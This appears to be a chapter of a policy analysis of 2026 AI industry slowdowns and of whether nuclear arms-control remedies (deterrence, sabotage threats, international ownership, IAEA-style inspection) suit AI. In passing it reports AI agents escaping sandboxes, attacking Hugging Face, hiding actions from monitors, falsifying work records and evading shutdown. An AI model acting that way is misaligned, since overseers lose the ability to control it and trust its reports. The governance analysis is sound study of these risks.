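Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that August to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. He noted that the comparison is imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. This is a major difference, because drivers under a yellow flag can slow down knowing that they will keep their places.

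OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time the company stopped training its most capable models and running them internally with tools. It set teams of agents to attack its defences, and they escaped from their sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

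OpenAI disclosed the restart three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) noted that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

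The clearest act of restraint that autumn was OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. OpenAI held back the finished model because of doubts about control. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

### The replies to Amodei

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His emphasis had changed since January, when he published a long warning about the dangers of AI. The remedies that *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) picked out from that warning were mostly about taxes, jobs and philanthropy. By September, the Hugging Face attack and the growing share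 of AI research done by AI had given Amodei two new reasons for caution. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security.

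These executives had agreed to little. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. He meant that progress should be slower than it could be, because safety work takes resources. Amodei wanted legal protection for companies that coordinated, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. Altman replied that companies could start safety work without waiting for an exemption or a new law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

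President Trump rejected any significant slowdown because he thought the United States had to keep its lead over China. Truman gave much the same reason in 1950. But Truman could overrule his scientists because the government owned the laboratories, whereas in 2026 the people asking for restraint ran the AI companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, used this fact to argue against them. "You guys are the frontier," he told Anthropic and OpenAI, and if their unreleased models were really so dangerous, they could simply agree not to build superintelligence.

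Sacks is right that nobody was forcing the two companies to continue. But they can't bind Google, Meta or the Chinese developers, and if either doubts the other, an informal promise won't remove that doubt. Sacks also suspected the companies of wanting rules that small competitors couldn't afford. The investor Michael Burry called their appeals self-serving, because a slowdown helps whoever is ahead. Both men may be right about the motive, but a company with a selfish reason to slow down is, if anything, more likely to do it.

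### Anthropic's six weeks

Eleven weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

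Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making its successors more capable, though safety research could continue. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security and was moving more than a hundred other employees. Smaller-scale research went on during the delay and would make up some of the lost time.

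Altman and Greg Brockman published their own statement a few hours later. They proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and raising the limit only as companies proved they had safeguards for the next level. They didn't propose a penalty for companies that broke the limit. OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than build it at the cost of human control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the article.

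The blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, was unimpressed because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule or would know when pretraining began. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, in its stock market flotation documents, which warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. The writer accepted that the schedule had changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

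Anthropic and Google kept releasing models after Amodei's September essay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It then paused further general releases of frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Anthropic, counts four Gemini 4 models released by Google between mid-October and 18 November.

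Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, relays a report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their strongest internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new models entirely.

### What the warnings changed

Tan's model of the race predicts that a limited disaster won't slow developers down, because the severity of a catastrophe doesn't affect when they deploy. The events of 2026 count against a simple version of this prediction. OpenAI stopped training twice after its agents broke out, and it withheld a model that had not yet harmed anybody. Amodei responded to a rival's accident by asking everyone to slow down, whereas Tan would expect a developer that trusts itself more than it trusts its rivals to hurry.

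Tan's model can account for part of this. Developers learned more from the Hugging Face attack about how easily they could lose control than about how bad a catastrophe would be. In Tan's formula, a higher risk of losing control makes developers wait for a slightly larger prize. With a deployment cost of 1, increasing the risk from 10% to 30% raises the minimum prize for which they would deploy from about 1.1 to about 1.4. A developer that expects an enormous prize would deploy at either level of risk.

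OpenAI also paused for a practical reason that the model leaves out. It needed to repair its sandbox to keep training safely, and it would have had reason to do this even without competitors. It resumed once it had fixed the faults it found. Pausing for repairs was responsible, but it doesn't mean OpenAI had decided to train less.

How much the companies gave up also depends on how fast they were moving. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because of help from AI. At that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks, which Anthropic did not do, would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks.

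### Spending a lead

The best evidence that a company will give up some of its lead for safety is Anthropic's handling of Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. That was a real commercial sacrifice, but delaying a release doesn't necessarily delay the next model, because the company can keep using the unreleased one for its own research. Delaying training comes closer to the promise, which is to let a rival catch up in capability.

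By that measure, Anthropic's six-week delay was a modest start. Amodei put American companies' lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, so a six-week delay uses up between about an eighth and a quarter of it. The year or two that he said in September he hoped to gain would use up all of it. Even the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants by 2028 would only just be enough. On his own figures, the United States' current lead is too short to give him the time he wants unless China slows down too.

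Others think the job needs much longer. *The Checklist*, an Alignment Forum discussion of what success in AI safety would involve, includes the goal of having more than three years before anyone has to build substantially superhuman AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. He would resume only if China was determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

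Racing to build a lead also takes away some of the time the leader hopes to spend on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he thinks it also lets Anthropic set an example on safety that other companies copy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that this example doesn't justify the acceleration, because rivals copy the racing as well and he thinks even Anthropic's precautions are woefully inadequate.

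A hopeful reading of 2026 is that the leading developers can slow down when they see danger. OpenAI halted its most important work within days of a fault, whereas the Manhattan Project continued after its original purpose disappeared. Investors didn't punish restraint either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though some funds had to buy them that day because a major stock index was adding the company.

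The more sceptical reading is that companies can slow down only as long as they don't lose their place in the race. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* treats this as a coordination problem that an enforced agreement could solve. Amodei and Altman now make similar arguments. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Congress had not passed such a law by the end of November.

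The sceptical reading fits the evidence better. The training pauses lasted weeks, covered only part of the work, and mostly followed incidents that the public had heard about or soon would. No company is known to have lost its position because of one. The pauses do show that stopping is physically and commercially possible, which people who call the race unstoppable tend to deny. But keeping a promise to use a lead for safety is harder, because the company would have to keep waiting while a rival catches up.

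Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, the one promise he has made that does not mention rivals. Only Anthropic can say when it has come to believe that, and it could do so too late, like the scientists who planned to argue about the bomb after the test and found that the decision had already been made. Anthropic faces a smaller version of the question in January, when it must decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. Google's newest models will be a few months old by then.

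## Which nuclear-age remedies carry over to AI

AI companies kept their pauses short in 2026 partly because none of them could count on its rivals to stop. The nuclear powers had the same problem. They threatened one another with retaliation, considered handing the technology to an international body, and eventually agreed to limits that inspectors could check. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from this history. But the nuclear remedies were meant to restrain governments, and one that works on a rival government may do nothing about an ASI that its own builders can't control.

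### Retaliation

Mutual assured destruction exists when two countries could each still destroy the other after a surprise nuclear attack. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) credits mutual assured destruction with limiting conflict between great powers since the late 1950s. This deterrence depends on second-strike capability, which Sam Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours as a state's ability to respond to a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own.

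In a crisis, a country with a thousand missiles in the open would be tempted to fire first because it might lose them all at once, while a country with a hundred missiles hidden on submarines could wait. In a 1990 joint statement, which Katzke and Futerman cite, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to favour weapons that were likely to survive, because this would reduce the incentive to strike first.

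Deterrence works on leaders because they have cities to lose and can decide not to attack. An uncontrolled ASI might have no territory or population that it valued, and some of its copies might be running in unknown locations. Bombing the data centres that housed it would hurt the country that built it, which would already be a victim. No government would choose to lose control of an ASI, and threats can't deter an accident. Mutual assured destruction made false alarms like the one Petrov faced in 1983 more dangerous, because a leader who believed the alarm had only minutes to respond.

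In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares the AI race to an image from Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of nuclear strategy. Two enemies stand in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to burn the room down, but each can take actions that make a fire more likely. Kluth also compares the race to Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Both comparisons capture the shared danger, but Chicken understates it in one respect. A driver who swerves avoids the crash, whereas a country that stops building ASI can still be harmed if its rival carries on and loses control.

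### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A threat might still influence the decision to build ASI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI proposed a form of deterrence, "mutual assured AI malfunction", aimed at that decision.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reasoned that a rival's ASI threatens a country whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival keeps control, it may dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The threatened country therefore has reason to stop the project before it succeeds. It could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, it could attack power stations or the data centres themselves. If each side expects the other to sabotage its project, neither has much to gain from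 racing to build ASI. To keep sabotage from causing a wider war, they suggested building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how each side would escalate.

One clear advantage of this proposal over ordinary deterrence is that the response comes before the disaster. A successful threat would deter the project and so prevent a loss of control.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the comparison with mutual assured destruction is misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if it is attacked. Under the sabotage proposal, a country has to attack first, in peacetime, and its target may have nuclear weapons. A government's threat to risk war over a training run is less credible than its threat to retaliate for the destruction of its cities.

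In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney stressed how little a saboteur would know about a rival's progress. Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but not a better algorithm. The saboteur also can't be sure of success. A developer can keep copies of its model's weights in several places and move to other data centres, so an attack might delay the project by months without ending it.

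At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis was more sympathetic, but argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs a threshold both sides can see. Hendrycks and his co-authors were especially worried about AI that improves itself with little human help, but by the time a rival could confirm that this was happening, it might be too late to intervene. This objection has become stronger since then, because AI development is now partly automated. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, while people still direct much of the research, and it is hard to say how much automation would justify an attack by China.

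Katzke and Futerman treat the same threat as a reason not to race. If China believed that an American ASI would soon defeat its nuclear deterrent, it might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. It would risk an all-out nuclear response from the United States, but it might see permanent subordination as the alternative. In a war game they cite, the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that such a war is especially plausible if the leading country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

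According to Katzke and Futerman, a country could race without a serious risk of war only in three situations:

- Its rivals don't understand what ASI could do. But then they aren't racing, and there is no need to beat them.
- It can hide how far it has got. But rivals could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning. But then the race is too close for the leader to spend time on safety.

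The fear of sabotage could prevent a race or start a war, depending on whether the leading side backs down. It might instead move its work underground and spread it across more sites. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger and more secret nuclear programme. Unlike the United States or China, Iraq couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Sabotage could also make a loss of control more likely. An attacker inside a developer's network might disable the systems that monitor a model but leave the model running. The threat of sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for an agreement, though it may give governments a reason to negotiate one.

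### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its most influential scientist, proposed a much more ambitious solution. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The committee didn't think inspection alone would work, because the same plants could produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. Under the proposal, only the authority could run such plants, so any enrichment plant that a government owned would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

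President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added that violators should be certain to face punishment and that no country should be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the control system was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would work out the controls separately. The Soviet Union had reasons to refuse the American version. It would have had to open its territory to foreigners and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States destroyed its bombs, its scientists would still know how to build more. The United States could also expect most members of the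 United Nations to take its side, so the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection. In July, while the talks continued, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll.

Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin wanted a bomb of his own. Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December. Five days later, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet consent and never took effect.

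Katzke and Futerman note that some researchers have proposed a single international project to build ASI. Such a project would face the same dispute over who goes first. China would have to open its data centres while American companies still had better models, and those companies' researchers would keep their knowledge even if the companies handed the models over. Both countries would also have to accept punishments they could not veto.

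Ownership would be harder to transfer than in 1946, when the US government owned the American bomb plants and could have given them up by treaty. Most of today's data centres and AI models belong to companies, whose shareholders would expect compensation.

International ownership also leaves a problem that Baruch didn't have, because an authority that owned every atomic bomb could lock them up, but one that built ASI would still have to control it. With no competitor, the authority could take much longer to test its systems. That would be a real gain, but it would not make an unsolved technical problem solvable, and somebody would still have to decide who could give the ASI orders.

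The more useful part of the 1946 proposal is the rule that made possession itself a violation. If governments agreed to require a licence to run any computing cluster above a certain size, inspectors who found an unlicensed one wouldn't have to work out whether its owner was trying to build ASI.

### What inspectors can count

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was less ambitious than international ownership. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, and in return gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that these members don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have cited the agency as a model for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation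 Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that people who borrow from nuclear history often mix up two kinds of verification. The IAEA inspects a country's civilian nuclear programme to check whether it is really civilian. In arms control, countries check one another's compliance with negotiated limits.

The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount needed for a bomb, in time for other countries to respond. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. Inspectors compare records with measurements:

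$$\text{missing} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 60, it should have 90 left. If inspectors measure only 82, the missing 8 kilograms are enough for a bomb. Measurements are never exact, so the IAEA also relies on seals, cameras and unannounced visits.

This works because the material is scarce and measurable, has few uses, and is usually under close state control. In a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who both study nuclear policy, argued that AI is different in each of these respects. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, published a version in Russian. The parts of an AI project differ a good deal from one another, however:

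| | Can inspectors count it? | What else is it for? | Who has it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plutonium and enriched uranium** | Yes, by measuring it | Power, research, medicine | Mostly states and closely regulated companies |
| **Advanced chips** | Yes at the factory, less easily after resale | Most kinds of AI work | Mostly companies |
| **Data centres** | Yes, if they are large | Ordinary cloud and AI services | Mostly companies |
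| **Model weights** | No, because anyone with access can copy them | Anything the model can do | Companies, and the public if the weights are open |
| **Algorithms** | No | Nearly all AI research | Anyone who learns them |

Chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium, because very few factories can make the most advanced ones. According to Minval, Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has proposed that only countries with adequate domestic regulation should be allowed to have powerful chips. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors lived for years outside a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk to check what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But a chip can serve customers and train a forbidden model on the same day, so inspectors would need to know what it was being used for as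 well as where it was.

Large data centres are also easy to find, because they use as much electricity as a city and give off a lot of heat. Weights and algorithms are much harder to find. Inspectors can't use the IAEA's equation to detect the theft of a model, because copying a file removes nothing from the original stock, and they can't confiscate an algorithm from someone who remembers it. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza* ("Luck can run out"), a Romanian account of the essay, similarly points out that people can copy, transfer and adapt models.

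An AI agreement would therefore have to rely on hardware. But Rendall and colleagues point out that estimates of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could agree on how many chips each had and still disagree about who was ahead.

### How well the nuclear rules worked

LaRoche and Panda think that people who want an IAEA for AI overrate the IAEA itself. As Minval recounts, South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes because the United States pressed them hard, offering protection and threatening to withdraw military support. The cost put Switzerland off. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to build it anyway. Even China and France, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, did not join it until 1992.

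The regime still deserves some credit. Inspections made cheating riskier, and the treaty gave the superpowers an agreed reason to pressure other countries. But the superpowers shared an interest in keeping those countries from getting nuclear weapons, whereas with AI the United States and China would mainly have to restrain themselves.

According to the essay, voters are also unlikely to support strict controls while the danger seems abstract. AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, and the escapes from test environments in 2026 caused no large-scale damage. But Hiroshima didn't lead to an agreement, since the Baruch Plan failed sixteen months later. The superpowers set up a hotline and signed a partial test ban only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in that crisis at between one in three and even. The near miss frightened both leaders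 and may have done more for arms control than the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed only on how many inspections a ban on all nuclear tests should allow each year. The United States wanted seven, to check whether tremors were earthquakes or underground explosions. The Soviet Union, which feared spying, offered three. That August, the two countries banned tests in the air, in space and underwater, which they could detect from a distance, and continued testing underground.

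An AI agreement could likewise cover very large training runs but not smaller experiments. The test ban reduced fallout but allowed the arms race to continue. An AI agreement with a similar gap could fail more seriously, because research below the limit might find ways to build ASI with less computing power, until a dangerous project could also stay below the limit.

### Whether an ASI project would stand out

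Katzke and Futerman (2025) are more optimistic about verification. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, they argue that an ASI project would need huge, dedicated computing clusters and many leading researchers, which intelligence agencies would notice. Because neither country's economy depends on ASI yet, banning it wouldn't disrupt existing services. They would combine intelligence gathering with outside auditors and on-chip mechanisms that help enforce the rules.

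This is convincing for a secret government project that starts from nothing, like Los Alamos, but less so for the companies now closest to AGI. The AI Frontiers article objects that AI, unlike nuclear technology, is a general-purpose technology, and that the same data centres can serve ordinary customers and train more capable models. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months, so these data centres already have many customers. If a company reaches ASI by improving its products step by step, there may be no separate project for a satellite to find. Inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing, and those records might reveal commercial or military secrets.

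Katzke and Futerman reply that verification needn't be perfect. With the payoffs in their trust dilemma, a government should hold back if its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. But that figure assumes that holding back alone is barely worse than a mutual race, with a payoff of 0 instead of 1. If holding back alone meant permanent domination by the rival, and its payoff were −50, a government would need to be about 86% confident. Failing to detect even one ASI project might change the balance of power, whereas missing a few warheads out of thousands rarely does. If governments believe ASI would be decisive, an agreement is more valuable to them, but they also have more to fear from cheating.

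Unlike plutonium, an AI system could also make inspection harder by tampering with evidence. In July, some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their work. Even with full access to its own computers, OpenAI at first missed one version of the models it was trying to shut down. Foreign inspectors, who would know far less, would do better to check chips and electricity than to rely on a model's good behaviour.

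Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements. It could certainly read more records than human inspectors, but the governments on both sides would first have to trust the AI doing the inspecting.

Panda thinks the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and expects the same with AI. That is no reason to delay the technical work. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped the two governments agree on how to verify limits on underground tests. American and Chinese engineers could likewise test ways of monitoring data centres before their governments agree on any limit.

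### A danger to the builder

One difference from nuclear weapons could make an agreement on AI easier. A country that secretly kept extra missiles in violation of a treaty could expect some military advantage. The missiles might cause an accident or provoke an enemy, but they couldn't act against the country on their own. A country that secretly built an ASI could lose control of it even if its rivals never found out. Countries are therefore less tempted to cheat, and an agreement can survive with less inspection.

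Katzke and Futerman point out that a government has reason to take this seriously even if it does not care about humanity in general, because its own state would be at risk.

Each side would also benefit if the other's systems were easier to control. In 1962, a Pentagon official publicly described the new electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them. Sharing methods for controlling AI would be more complicated, because a model that follows instructions reliably is also more useful to an army. Methods for shutting a model down or detecting an escape would be easier to share.

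However, the danger won't restrain a government that is confident in its own engineers. An agreement would need enough shared evidence of the risk to change that government's mind, and enough inspection to catch it if it breaks the terms.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to address a narrower problem. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). The agreement covers one use of AI, but it doesn't limit how capable either country's systems may become.

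Axios reported that after Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. A dialogue lets the two governments compare their views of the danger, but it doesn't limit what either may build.

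In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. Domestic rules would also make an international agreement more useful, because a government can't promise restraint on behalf of companies it doesn't supervise.

The incident channel is modeled on the Cold War hotline, which let leaders explain what their own forces were doing. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would need to know quickly that Washington had not ordered an attack. But Washington would have nothing to report until the laboratory knew what its agents had done, and OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after it was over.
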